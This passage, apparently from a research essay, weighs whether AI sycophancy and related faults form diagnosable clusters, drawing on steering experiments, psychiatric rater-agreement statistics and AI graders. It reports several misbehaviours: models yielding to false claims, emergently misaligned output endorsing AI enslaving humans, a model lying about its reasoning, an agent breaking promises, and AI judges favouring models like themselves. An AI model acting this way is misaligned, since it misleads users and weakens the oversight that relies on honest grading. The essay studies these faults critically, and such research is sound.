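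The philosopher Richard Boyd offered a looser account, which Fried applied to mental disorders. In this account, no single property is essential, but some mechanism makes the properties likely to occur together. The mechanism might be a common cause, links between the properties, or a mixture. The effect of losing one property therefore depends on its role. Fried uses the example of giraffes, which need strong hearts because they have long necks. A giraffe with a short neck would not need a strong heart, but one without spots still would.

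Suppose a developer trains a model to stop giving unwarranted praise. The table shows what each account predicts for the other seven behaviours.

| Account | Effect on the other behaviours |
|---|---|
| Common cause | None, unless the training also changes the cause |
| Symptoms cause one another | Those that praise was encouraging become rarer |
| Property cluster | Depends on whether praise helps to sustain them |
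| No cluster at all | None |

A correlation between praise and overconfidence would fit any of the first three accounts. Removing one behaviour can reveal links between behaviours, but it can't distinguish a common cause from no cluster. To tell those two apart, a researcher has to change the suspected cause and see whether several behaviours change with it. Both experiments are easier to run on models than on patients.

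### Changing one behaviour at a time

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could change a model's agreement and praise separately. They distinguished sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim, from genuine agreement, in which the claim is true. They used simple questions, such as 18 − 12, and kept only those the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view.

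A language model processes text in layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for responses that showed a behaviour and subtracted the average for responses that didn't. The difference is a direction associated with that behaviour. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model is answering, which is called steering, should make the behaviour more common.

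In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of .99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to .07, so the two kinds of agreement were distinguishable in the model's activations even though the model repeated the user's answer in both cases. The direction for praise had a similarity below .2 with both kinds of agreement at every layer.

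Steering had similarly selective effects. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, across the layers at which the researchers intervened.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
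| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that praise and agreement don't drive each other in these models. It is much weaker evidence against a common cause in training, because changing one behaviour directly can leave the cause of both in place. The researchers also added the praise to the example responses themselves and varied it independently of agreement. Their experiment shows that a model can flatter without giving way, but not whether models that flatter more in ordinary use also give way more.

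The separation was less clear in longer conversations, where a user kept pressing a false assumption. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in about a quarter of a turn earlier and change its position 0.14 more times per conversation. Steering it towards genuine agreement hardly affected when it gave in, but added 0.10 changes of position per conversation. Neither affected praise, but Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no realistic test designed to elicit it.

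There is some evidence that one symptom can bring on others, although it concerns depression and mania. Lee and colleagues found directions for 12 symptoms, such as guilt and grandiosity, in 12 open models. They asked each model 30 questions about these symptoms in each of 50 rounds. For each question, the model could see only its previous answers to the other 29. The researchers steered one symptom upwards for the first 25 rounds, then stopped. Other symptoms of the same disorder also rose, and many stayed high after the steering ended. Symptoms of the opposite disorder responded less.

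The network theory predicts this pattern, but the task itself could also produce it, because a model that reads its own gloomy answers will tend to write more of them, as it would when continuing a gloomy story. Lee and colleagues reply that if the model were only keeping its text coherent, a single symptom should be the hardest to undo. But they found that telling a model to respond normally worked less well when they had activated several symptoms at once. That was true of the larger models, while most of those with fewer than four billion parameters showed the opposite. A similar experiment could test the eight behaviours, for example by steering a model towards more praise for a while and then checking whether it becomes more overconfident.

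### Three factors in how people see sycophancy

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* looked for clusters in people's impressions of chatbots. It began with 30 statements covering nine proposed aspects of sycophancy. In each of three studies, about 290 people read one conversation and then rated the chatbot in it. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together, left eight statements in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

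The three groups were also related to one another. The researchers estimated that a single general factor accounted for 70% of the variation in total scores in the second study and 61% in the third. Two features of the design may make the groups look more like parts of a single syndrome than they are. The researchers dropped many statements that fitted poorly, including those about hedging and insincerity, so the remaining ones were bound to fit together fairly well. They also used conversations from a chatbot instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. These instructions changed agreement and flattery at the same time, so ratings of the two would be correlated across the whole sample even if the behaviours were otherwise unrelated.

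The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the correlation between agreement and obsequiousness among people who rated the same kind of chatbot. If equal numbers of people rated each kind, the correlation drops from .61 to about .22 in the second study. The same calculation reduces it from .49 to about .27 in the third. Most of the apparent connection therefore came from the instructions. The remainder describes how readers' impressions varied, which needn't match how models differ.

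Adding up the three groups also hides the fact that two of them relate to trust in opposite directions. People trusted a chatbot less when they found it obsequious (correlations of −.26 and −.34 in the two studies) and more when they found it excited (.24 and .25), while the total score had almost no relationship with trust (−.08 and −.11). Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which two other behaviours also had different effects. Validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, whereas one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme.

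### Changing the training

Training can change several behaviours at once. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the model's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and then asked them factual and medical questions. The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users added a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the gap grew to 11 points.

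Two of the models also went through the same training with replies rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the warm style caused the warm models' extra errors, not the additional training. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Its abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

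Warmth, factual mistakes and agreement with false beliefs therefore rose together, although the researchers had trained only for warmth. But about 7 points of the 11-point gap reflect general unreliability, because the warm models' error rate was that much higher even when users expressed no belief. The remaining 4 points or so reflect extra deference. A tester who asked only the questions in which users stated false beliefs would have mistaken the general unreliability for sycophancy.

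A more dramatic example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, about 20% of its answers to selected questions unrelated to code were misaligned, including malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues found directions inside models for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. When they trained models on data meant to bring out one of these traits, others sometimes increased too.

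The effects of narrow training can also depend on what the model learned to do. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, models learned to choose a depressed or paranoid response from a list of four, outputting only the option's number during training. They still became more likely to complete ordinary sentences in negative or suspicious ways. The depressed and paranoid versions had partly different profiles, so the training didn't just make every answer worse.

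These experiments support the idea that the behaviours have common causes in training. This is compatible with the separate directions that Vennemeyer and colleagues found, because a developer who rewards friendliness may strengthen two distinct behaviours at once. If so, the clusters depend on how developers train their models. Training for warmth and training on insecure code produce different groups of faults, and a new training method could break up a familiar group. A symptom list based on the models of 2025 might therefore no longer describe a cluster a year later.

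### Do seven behaviours share one cause?

In *M-CARE*, Jeong makes the boldest claim about a common cause. He attributes seven cases to RLHF (training on human ratings), which he says rewards seeming competent and agreeable over being so. Five are habits that the agent Hazel_OC reported in itself, such as not asking for clarification, finishing pointless tasks and breaking promises. The other two are the sycophancy cases, one in medical diagnosis and one in the GPT-4o update.

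The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin because most of the cases rest on one agent's account of itself. The agent also supplied part of the explanation for the missing questions, suggesting that RLHF had penalised showing uncertainty. A model can produce that explanation from what people have written about RLHF, without access to its own training history.

The two sycophancy cases come from published sources, and Jeong treats them as independent confirmation. The GPT-4o case is more useful because the model's behaviour changed after an update, and OpenAI could compare the two versions. It supports a link between training and sycophancy, but it isn't evidence either way on whether RLHF makes agents finish pointless tasks.

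Jeong's explanation could also fit almost any fault. He says that an agent won't stop because RLHF rewards looking thorough, but if the agent had stopped too early, he could have said that RLHF rewards looking efficient. To make the claim testable, he would need to predict which behaviours should increase after RLHF and which shouldn't, then measure all of them in the same models before and after.

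Jeong plans a comparison of this kind for another behaviour, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude models cooperated almost all the time, which looked like a result of RLHF. Among the small open models he tested next, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B always cooperated, but in matches between copies of Llama 3.1 8B, both players cooperated in only 53% of rounds. He concluded that the tendency to cooperate doesn't simply increase with RLHF or model size, and that its causes remain unclear. Testing a wider range of models could similarly undermine the seven-case claim.

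*M-CARE* also sketches a network account, in which an agent that doesn't ask when it is unsure accumulates more uncertainty, so its confidence becomes less justified. When Hazel_OC was given explicit instructions on when to ask for clarification, it reported no mistakes that needed reworking over the next ten days. This result could have helped to distinguish the accounts if the researcher had also tracked the agent's confidence and broken promises. If asking more questions also improved its calibration, that would favour a link between the two behaviours.

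### Twenty models are a small sample

The experiments so far mostly changed behaviours within a few models. A label for comparing models also needs evidence that the behaviours go together across models. The obvious approach is to measure all eight behaviours in, say, 20 models and calculate the correlations. Suppose praise and overconfidence have a correlation of .4. The usual way to find a 95% interval is to convert the correlation r to

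z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Here z is 0.424 and the standard error is 0.243, so the interval for z runs from −0.052 to 0.899. Converting back gives a correlation between −.05 and .72. The two behaviours could be unrelated or could nearly always go together.

This calculation treats the 20 models as independent, which they rarely are. Developers release several versions of one model, train new models on the output of old ones, and use much of the same internet text. If the 20 models came from five developers, and each developer's four models behaved identically, there would be only five independent observations. Real samples usually fall between this extreme and full independence.

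| Independent models | 95% interval for a correlation of .4 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −.75 to .95 |
| 10 | −.31 to .82 |
| 20 | −.05 to .72 |
| 300 | .30 to .49 |

The last row shows why psychologists like large samples. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* aimed for 300 people in each study because that is a common recommendation for factor analysis. Nobody could find 300 independently developed language models. Testing the same 20 models on more prompts would measure each one more precisely, but the sample would still be 20 models.

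Existing comparisons also draw on few model families. The 12 models that Lee and colleagues tested come from three families, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, so their finding that larger models have denser links between symptoms rests on fewer than 12 independent cases. Jeong tested mainly Claude models and warns that conclusions from one family can mislead. He found that models that looked evenly matched against others in their family performed quite differently against models from other companies.

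Eight behaviours form 28 pairs, so even if none were truly related, one or two pairs would be expected to pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. Differences in capability can also produce correlations. A weak model may drop correct answers and overstate its confidence because it has little grasp of the subject. The two behaviours would then be correlated across a mixture of weak and strong models, even if weakness were all that linked them. Researchers should therefore compare models of similar ability, or at least adjust for ability.

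Experiments such as the one by Ibrahim and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty because they compare each model with a retrained copy of itself, which has the same ancestry, size and original training data. A researcher with a small budget would learn more about a possible cluster by retraining five models than by ranking 20.

### When one model gets several labels

Psychiatric labels overlap heavily. In a survey of 9,282 adults in the United States (Kessler et al., 2005), 45% of those with a disorder in the past year had more than one. This may be because two disorders share a cause, because one leads to the other, or because the DSM has split a single problem in two.

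Sometimes the criteria themselves overlap. Generalized anxiety disorder requires three of six symptoms, and disturbed sleep, fatigue and poor concentration are on both that list and the list for depression. A depressed patient with all three therefore already has enough of the listed symptoms for the anxiety diagnosis, though it also requires months of excessive worry.

DSA-1 has a clearer case of double counting. *Chapter C* defines Overconfidence Bias Disorder as excessive certainty when the grounds are weak or the answer is wrong. A model qualifies if there is a "significant mismatch between confidence level and actual accuracy". *Chapter H* defines Confidence Calibration Disorder as either overconfidence or underconfidence, and its first criterion describes a model that claims to be 80% confident but is right only half the time. That model meets the criteria for both disorders, as does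 any model whose stated confidence is far too high, because the first disorder is essentially the overconfidence half of the second.

The two chapters suggest different causes and treatments for what may be the same fault. *Chapter C* attributes it to training that favours assertive answers, and recommends changing the rewards or telling the model to admit uncertainty. *Chapter H* attributes it to the way the model calculates probabilities, and recommends adjusting them after training. Both explanations may be correct for some models, but the criteria don't help an engineer tell which applies.

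In the DSA-1 flowchart for *Chapter H*, one question is whether the system is "underconfident when correct, and overconfident when wrong". A model that is overconfident about everything wouldn't fit that description, although it meets the written criteria. In the flowchart for *Chapter C*, a question about excessive certainty comes before the one that identifies Hallucination Disorder, which is whether the model states false information confidently. Since the first "yes" ends the process, a model that confidently invents facts will usually get the overconfidence label before reaching the hallucination question.

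Other labels overlap too. A model that regularly and insistently agrees with users that the Earth is flat meets the DSA-1 test for Pathological Sycophancy Disorder. It could also qualify for Prompt-Induced Hallucination Disorder, Hallucination Disorder, Overconfidence Bias Disorder and Confidence Calibration Disorder. DSA-1 says it's important to distinguish sycophancy from hallucination, but also lists sycophancy as part of the mechanism of hallucination. Someone counting diagnoses would judge this model much worse than one with a single diagnosis, even though it might have only one bad habit.

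Two labels are worth keeping separate if some models have one without the other and the difference affects what a developer should do. Sycophancy and overconfidence probably meet both conditions, since an overconfident model can keep its answer when a user objects. The two confidence disorders don't meet them as written. A single entry for poor calibration that records the direction of the error would cover both.

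### Looking for a gap

Even if several behaviours go together, models might differ only in degree, with no "zone of rarity" between low and high scores. The simplest check is to plot the scores and look for two humps, but two real groups can easily produce a single hump. If the groups are the same size and have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, two humps appear only when their averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

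The psychologist Paul Meehl developed a more sensitive set of methods, called taxometrics. One of them uses three symptoms at a time, for example overstated confidence, unwarranted praise and abandoning correct answers. The researcher sorts the models by overstated confidence, divides them into slices, and calculates the covariance of the other two behaviours (how far they rise and fall together) within each slice.

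If there are two distinct groups, and praise and dropped answers are unrelated within each group, the covariance in a slice is

p(1 − p) × D₁ × D₂,

where p is the share of the slice that belongs to the affected group, and D₁ and D₂ are the differences between the two groups' average rates of praise and of dropped answers. Say both differences are 30 percentage points. In a slice where 10% of the models are affected, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 30 × 30 = 81. Where half are affected, it rises to 225, and where all are affected, it falls to zero. A plot across the slices therefore has a peak. If the behaviours vary along a single continuum, the plot is usually fairly flat. Modern studies also simulate both possibilities and check which one the real data resemble more closely.

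Psychological differences between people usually fit a continuum better than distinct categories. Haslam and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over Categories*, pooled 317 findings from 183 articles on personality and mental disorders. Findings that favoured a continuum outnumbered those that favoured a distinct category by five to one. Autism, alcohol use disorder and problem gambling were among six plausible exceptions. Studies that used older versions of the methods were about five times as likely to report a category, so many of the earlier categories were probably errors.

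There is little reason to expect AI behaviours to be more clearly divided. Jeong suggests that many of the conditions he describes are extremes on continuous dimensions, such as how readily a model changes when its instructions do. His survival simulation did show a sharp break, but it was between two states of the same agent and doesn't divide models into those with a disorder and those without. As agents ran out of energy, their behaviour got gradually worse, then changed abruptly once their energy fell below a tipping point. Some collapsed, some became hyperactive and some became efficient.

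Taxometric studies usually need at least 300 cases, which again rules out a proper test on independent models. Related models could also create false gaps in the scores. If a sample included 15 versions of one developer's flattering model and 15 of another's blunt one, their scores would form two groups and the covariance plot might well have a peak, but the gap would only separate two companies' products. Before treating such a gap as the boundary of a disorder, a researcher should check whether it remains when each developer contributes only one model.

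## Agreement between raters

A search for clusters or gaps relies on raters' marks for each model, and two raters can mark the same conversation differently. Counting how often they agree can be misleading. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations that Anthropic examined, so a rater who marked every conversation as not sycophantic, without reading any of them, would agree with Anthropic 91% of the time.

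### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each applied the label at the same rate but to random cases. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly. For the rater who reads nothing, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.91, so kappa is 0.

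*Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* provides a real example, in which 60 people took the same structured interview twice. The table shows how many were diagnosed with any depressive disorder.

| | First interview: no | First interview: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Second interview: no | 37 | 2 |
| Second interview: yes | 3 | 18 |

The two interviews gave the same result for 55 of 60 people, or 91.7%. The first produced 20 diagnoses and the second 21, so by chance both would be positive in 20/60 × 21/60 = 11.7% of cases and negative in 40/60 × 39/60 = 43.3%. The agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is therefore 0.55, and kappa is (0.917 − 0.55) / 0.45 = .81.

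Two rarer diagnoses in the same study also had five disagreements each, and so the same raw agreement, but their kappas were lower.

| Diagnosis | Diagnosed in both interviews | Diagnosed in only one | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any depressive disorder | 18 | 5 | 91.7% | .81 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 8 | 5 | 91.7% | .71 |
| Panic disorder | 5 | 5 | 91.7% | .62 |

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this is a defect in kappa. The lower figure seems fair for panic disorder, because of the ten people who received the diagnosis at least once, five received it in only one of their two interviews. The high raw agreement comes mostly from people who plainly didn't have the disorder.

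Kappas are hard to compare when the behaviour's base rate differs. Suppose two graders each mark a behaviour correctly 90% of the time, whether or not it is present, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of transcripts however common the behaviour is. If half the transcripts contain it, their kappa is .64. If a tenth do, it drops to .39, and if a twentieth do, to .25. A laboratory that tests mostly well-behaved models will therefore report lower kappas than one that tests models that misbehave more often, even if its graders are just as careful. Reports of kappa should include the base rate.

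### The DSM-5 field trials

Before publishing DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association tested whether clinicians using the draft criteria would agree. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) reports that 279 clinicians at 11 academic centres interviewed 2,246 patients, more than 86% of whom returned for a second interview with a different clinician. Both clinicians were new to the patient, and neither knew the other's conclusion. The interviews took place between four hours and two weeks apart, so patients had little time to recover or fall ill in between. Clinicians asked their usual questions and then filled in a computerised checklist of the criteria. They had an hour of training online and three hours in person, roughly what any clinician could get once the manual was out.

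For a rare disorder that affects 5% of a clinic's patients, estimating kappa precisely would take a random sample of about 560 people. The researchers instead sorted patients by their existing diagnoses or symptoms, sampled more heavily from the rare groups, and weighted the results to match the clinic's real population.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reports the results, including adult figures for three common diagnoses.

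| Diagnosis | Kappa at each site | Pooled kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | .42, .27, .25, .13 | .28 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | .20 | .20 (one site) |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | .69, .63 | .67 |

The version of kappa used in these trials is the chance of a second positive diagnosis for patients whose first was positive, minus that chance for patients whose first was negative. About 30% of patients at the depression sites had depression, and kappa was .28. The second clinician therefore had about a 50% chance of diagnosing depression in a patient the first had diagnosed with it, and a 22% chance in a patient the first had not. For PTSD, the chances were about 82% and 15%.

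Agreement was much better for PTSD than for depression, which is surprising because PTSD's rule admits 636,120 combinations of symptoms and depression's admits 227. Evidently, a rule that allows great variety can still produce good agreement. Regier and colleagues suggest that overlapping disorders explain part of the difference. At the Houston site, many patients met the criteria for some combination of PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder. If one clinician diagnosed all four and another attributed all the symptoms to PTSD, they would agree about PTSD and disagree about the other three. Experience may also have helped, since both PTSD sites included veterans' hospitals, where clinicians see the disorder often.

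Agreement also varied by site. Borderline personality disorder had a kappa of .75 in Toronto and .34 in Houston, and mild neurocognitive disorder had .76 at the Mayo Clinic and .18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. A single kappa for the criteria doesn't show this variation, and neither would a single kappa for a behaviour checklist for AI models that its inventors had tested on their own transcripts.

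### What counts as acceptable?

Clarke and colleagues called a kappa of .40 to .59 "good" and .20 to .39 "questionable". Their target was "good", but the kappas for depression and generalized anxiety were below that.

The argument over these standards began before the results appeared. Some of the researchers behind the trials warned that a kappa above .8 would be almost miraculous, and proposed that .2 to .4 would be acceptable. They pointed to the rest of medicine, where doctors who examined the same patients separately had kappas of .36 to .60 for spotting anaemia by looking inside the eyelid, and .07 to .26 for findings in pelvic examinations.

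Spitzer objected. His own DSM-III field trials had reached an overall kappa of .66 when clinicians interviewed patients separately, so he considered anything below .6 a cause for concern. He also noticed that one of the medical comparisons, a study of children's skin infections with kappas around .4, had described its own agreement as poor. The planners answered that clinicians in the DSM-III trials had chosen which patients to include, and that nobody had made sure the two interviews were independent. Four of the perfect kappas in those trials were based on three cases or fewer.

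The planners were probably right that the old figures were too high, but .28 is still inadequate. If a second clinician would have diagnosed depression in only half of a drug trial's patients, a disappointing result could mean that the drug failed or that many of the patients had something else. Depression's criteria had not changed since DSM-IV, so the problem existed before DSM-5 and was exposed by more careful trials.

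### Recordings and separate interviews

Many earlier studies got higher kappas partly because the second clinician watched or listened to the first clinician's interview. A 2015 study compared this method with a separate second interview in one group of psychiatric patients, using DSM-IV criteria. Kappa averaged .80 for the 49 patients whose second rating came from a recording, and .47 for the 218 who had a second interview. Patients' reports of their symptoms were highly stable between interviews, and changes in those reports were unrelated to changes in diagnosis. Much of the lost agreement therefore seems to have come from the interviewing rather than from changes in the patients.

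A second rater working from a recording can't ask questions the first clinician left out. If she never asked about spending sprees, neither rater hears about them, and both mark mania absent. The recording can also reveal her opinion. *Psychometric evaluation of the Clinical Interview for Externalizing Disorders (ILF-EXTERNAL)*, a study of an interview about children's behaviour, gives the example of an interviewer who asks a parent, "So the forgetfulness is very pronounced?" A second rater who hears that question can guess the first one's rating.

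Two people who score the same transcripts from an AI model are like clinicians who rate the same recorded interview. Two laboratories that each write prompts, run the model and score the replies are more like clinicians who interview a patient separately. A buyer who wants to know whether another laboratory would give a model the same label needs evidence from separate tests, but most published agreement figures for AI behaviour come from shared transcripts. A high kappa on shared transcripts shows that the scoring instructions are clear, but not whether another team's prompts would have brought out the behaviour.

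Two laboratories that disagree about a model's label could find the source by exchanging transcripts and each scoring both sets. If their scores agree, but only the first laboratory's transcripts meet the criteria for the label, then either the prompts drew out different behaviour or chance produced different replies, and rewriting the scoring instructions would not help. If they score the same transcripts differently, the instructions are the first thing to check.

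### The pilot study for *Psychopathia Machinalis*

Watson and Hessami tested agreement in a pilot for *Psychopathia Machinalis*. Twelve professional colleagues read 20 short descriptions of incidents and picked the best of three diagnoses for each. Three of the participants called themselves experts, six "adept" and three novices. On average, a participant chose the most popular answer 83.8% of the time, and one pair of experts had a kappa of .70. Watson and Hessami conclude that the categories are intuitive and functionally distinct.

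Participants agreed with the most popular answer 83.8% of the time, but even random answers would agree with it fairly often, because each participant's vote helps decide which answer is most popular. If 12 people guess at random among three options, the most popular option gets an average of 5.7 votes, or 48%. The participants did much better than this, though their agreement is less impressive than 83.8% looks without that baseline.

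The kappa of .70 is impressive for such a small exercise, but very uncertain. If chance agreement is one in three, it corresponds to the two experts choosing the same answer for 16 of the 20 incidents, which gives a 95% interval of about .44 to .96. The DSM-5 investigators put results this imprecise in a separate table and declined to interpret them. Watson and Hessami also give a kappa for only one of the three possible pairs of experts.

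A bigger problem is that the descriptions often contain the answer. Each option came with a short explanation, and several descriptions use nearly the same words as one of these explanations.

| Incident | Phrase in the description | Gloss on one of the options |
|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA, 2022 | "expressing fear of deletion" | "Expresses fear of being shut down or deleted" |
| Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, 2025 | "lies about its own reasoning" | "Lies about its own reasoning process" |
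| Microsoft's Bing Chat, 2023 | "a fragmented sense of self" | "Inconsistent or fragmented sense of identity" |

Someone who knew nothing about AI could get these questions right by matching phrases. The wrong options were also sometimes easy to dismiss. In one incident, a sorting routine produced by DeepMind's AlphaDev gave wrong results for some inputs. The description gave the cause as "internal subagents optimizing conflicting goals", and the options were conflict between subagents, excessive niceness, and creating imaginary companions. Watson and Hessami say they chose the format to test fine distinctions between related disorders, but a rater could rule out imaginary companions as the cause of a sorting bug without making any.

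Participants also couldn't answer that an incident showed no disorder. One description concerns Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of faulty code. Another concerns Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded to worship AI. All 12 participants had to choose a diagnosis for the church incident, although no AI system does anything in the description. In real use, raters must first decide whether the behaviour is abnormal, as the DSM-5 clinicians had to for every diagnosis they considered. Raters may well disagree more about that than about which name fits best.

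The pilot also left out most of the diagnostician's work. A person auditing a model would start with long transcripts, notice that something was wrong, and choose among 32 dysfunctions, perhaps assigning more than one. Watson and Hessami had already picked out the important behaviour, summarised it and cut the choices to three. The pilot was a reasonable first check on whether colleagues understand the names. A stronger pilot would give raters unedited transcripts, including ordinary ones, with the full list and a "none of these" option.

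### Do explicit criteria ensure agreement?

Jeong relies on written criteria to ensure that different evaluators of a model reach the same diagnosis. The DSM-III task force had the same hope for its criteria, but depression, which has had explicit criteria since 1972, had a kappa of .28 in the DSM-5 trials.

*Model Medicine* says its criteria have had "limited clinical testing", and its single case report can't show whether a second team would agree. The companion behavioural test is specified more fully, with 12 measurements, each repeated in three scenarios, but Jeong acknowledges that nobody has validated it beyond the first case studies.

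Evaluators could easily disagree about some of the criteria, such as whether a trait is "pervasive" or "inflexible", and Jeong changed his own mind about Mistral. A second team would also need to be independent of the first. Jeong credits six AI collaborators, four instances of Claude and two of Gemini, with work that included research design and data analysis. If another team used the same models to interpret its results, it might repeat Jeong's judgements for the same reasons.

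### How rating errors reach the label

Small error rates on individual behaviours can produce a large error rate on the label when a model is close to the threshold. Suppose an invented label, "excessive accommodation", requires four of eight behaviours, and a rater judges each behaviour correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors.

A model that truly has exactly four behaviours gets the label if the rater misses no more of them than she wrongly adds. Call the number missed M and the number wrongly added F. Each is a count of errors in four judgements, with a 10% chance of error each time, so the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 errors are .6561, .2916, .0486, .0036 and .0001. The chance that M and F are equal is the sum of the squares of these numbers:

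.6561² + .2916² + .0486² + .0036² + .0001² ≈ .518.

In the remaining 48.2% of cases, M is as likely to be the smaller number as the larger. The chance that the model gets the label is therefore .518 + .482/2, or about 76%. Two independent raters agree if both apply the label or both withhold it:

.759² + .241² ≈ .63.

The same method gives the figures for other models.

| Behaviours the model really has | Chance that a rater applies the label | Chance that two raters agree |
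|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 83% |
| 3 | 32% | 57% |
| 4 | 76% | 63% |
| 5 | 94% | 88% |
| 6 | 99% | 97% |

These raters agree on any single behaviour 82% of the time. Counting behaviours to assign a label raises agreement for a model with six of them, because a couple of mistakes don't change the label. It lowers agreement for a model with three or four, because one mistake in the wrong direction can change the label. If the raters were more careful and judged 95% of behaviours correctly, agreement about a model with four would rise only from 63% to 74%.

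How often raters agree on a checklist label depends on how many of the listed behaviours real models show. Raters will rarely disagree if most models show either one behaviour or seven, but the label will be unreliable, even with good raters, if most show three or four. A pilot that tests only models with many of the behaviours or none will miss this problem, just as a psychiatric study can inflate its kappa by recruiting only obviously ill and obviously healthy people.

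Raters can also agree on the label but disagree about the behaviours. The chance that two of these raters mark all eight behaviours identically is 0.82⁸, or about 20%. If they label a model for partly different reasons, a developer who reads their reports would get different advice about what to fix.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A rater who finds a chatbot's tone charming may overlook both its excessive praise and the criticism it left out. If one impression affects several marks, the errors go in the same direction and don't cancel out. Two raters who share that impression will make the same mistakes, so they will agree more often than the table suggests.

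### AI models as raters

Researchers now rarely have people read every transcript. *ELEPHANT* and *SycEval* both used a language model to grade replies, which is cheap enough to do for thousands of conversations. As a result, AI models now do much of the work of measuring other AI models' behaviour.

Evidence on how closely such graders match people is mixed. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models mark answers to factual questions, a task on which human markers agree closely. Only the best and largest models came reasonably close to the human marks, and even they agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The models also tended to be lenient. Newer models are better at reading, but judging whether praise is warranted is harder than checking a fact. Human ratings are also a less reliable standard for that task, given how much the 106 surveyed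 experts disagreed about sycophancy.

The AI raters in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* clearly separated the flattering chatbot from the one that challenged users. But this is the easy case, and it doesn't show how the raters would score a reply that is only slightly too kind.

AI graders can also repeat the same mistake. The grader that rejected "$8.4M" in the financial-document study by Sánchez (2026) would reject it every time, so two runs would show excellent agreement while both containing the error. Psychiatrists would call this consistency intra-rater reliability, the easiest kind of reliability to achieve.

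A second grader from the same family is only a slightly better check. The two models may have learned from much of the same text, and from ratings by people with the same tastes. If those people liked warm replies, both graders may rate a gushing reply as normal. Suppose each grader judges 90% of transcripts correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of transcripts and are right on 99% of those. If their errors are identical, they agree on every transcript and are right on 90%. Graders with identical errors would therefore have a perfect kappa, although the second adds no information. If they assessed a model with exactly four of the eight behaviours, they would always agree about the label, and both would wrongly withhold it in 24% of assessments.

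Real graders' errors are partly correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Sharing a developer or an architecture made errors more alike, so choosing graders from different companies should help. But the larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even across companies, so better graders may be less independent of one another.

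This matters most when a model grades models related to it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' capability. If a Claude model graded Claude and Gemini for sycophancy, some of the difference between their scores could come from the grader. Repeating the grading with a Gemini model and comparing the two sets of scores would help reveal this, but it would miss any bias that both graders share.

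To find errors that similar models share, a tester needs answers from another source. She can have several people grade a random sample of transcripts, including borderline ones, and report the AI grader's kappa against them separately for each behaviour. She can also plant known cases, for example by adding undeserved praise to half of a set of neutral replies and counting how often the grader flags it. If two graders both miss the same planted praise, their agreement that other replies contain none is weak evidence that they're right.

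## Stability across prompts, settings and versions

A model's label could change when someone rewrites its system prompt, even if two graders mark every transcript identically. Whether the original label was wrong depends on what it was meant to describe.

### What is the patient?

A tester might diagnose a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a product built on them, a persona an operator has given the model, or a single conversation. Suppose an online shop builds an assistant on a model, and a tester marks sycophancy as present when at least 20% of its replies show it. The rates below are invented.

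| What the tester diagnoses | Replies tested | Sycophantic replies | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Many system prompts, personas and topics | 12% | absent |
| The shop's assistant | The shop's system prompt and typical customers | 26% | present |
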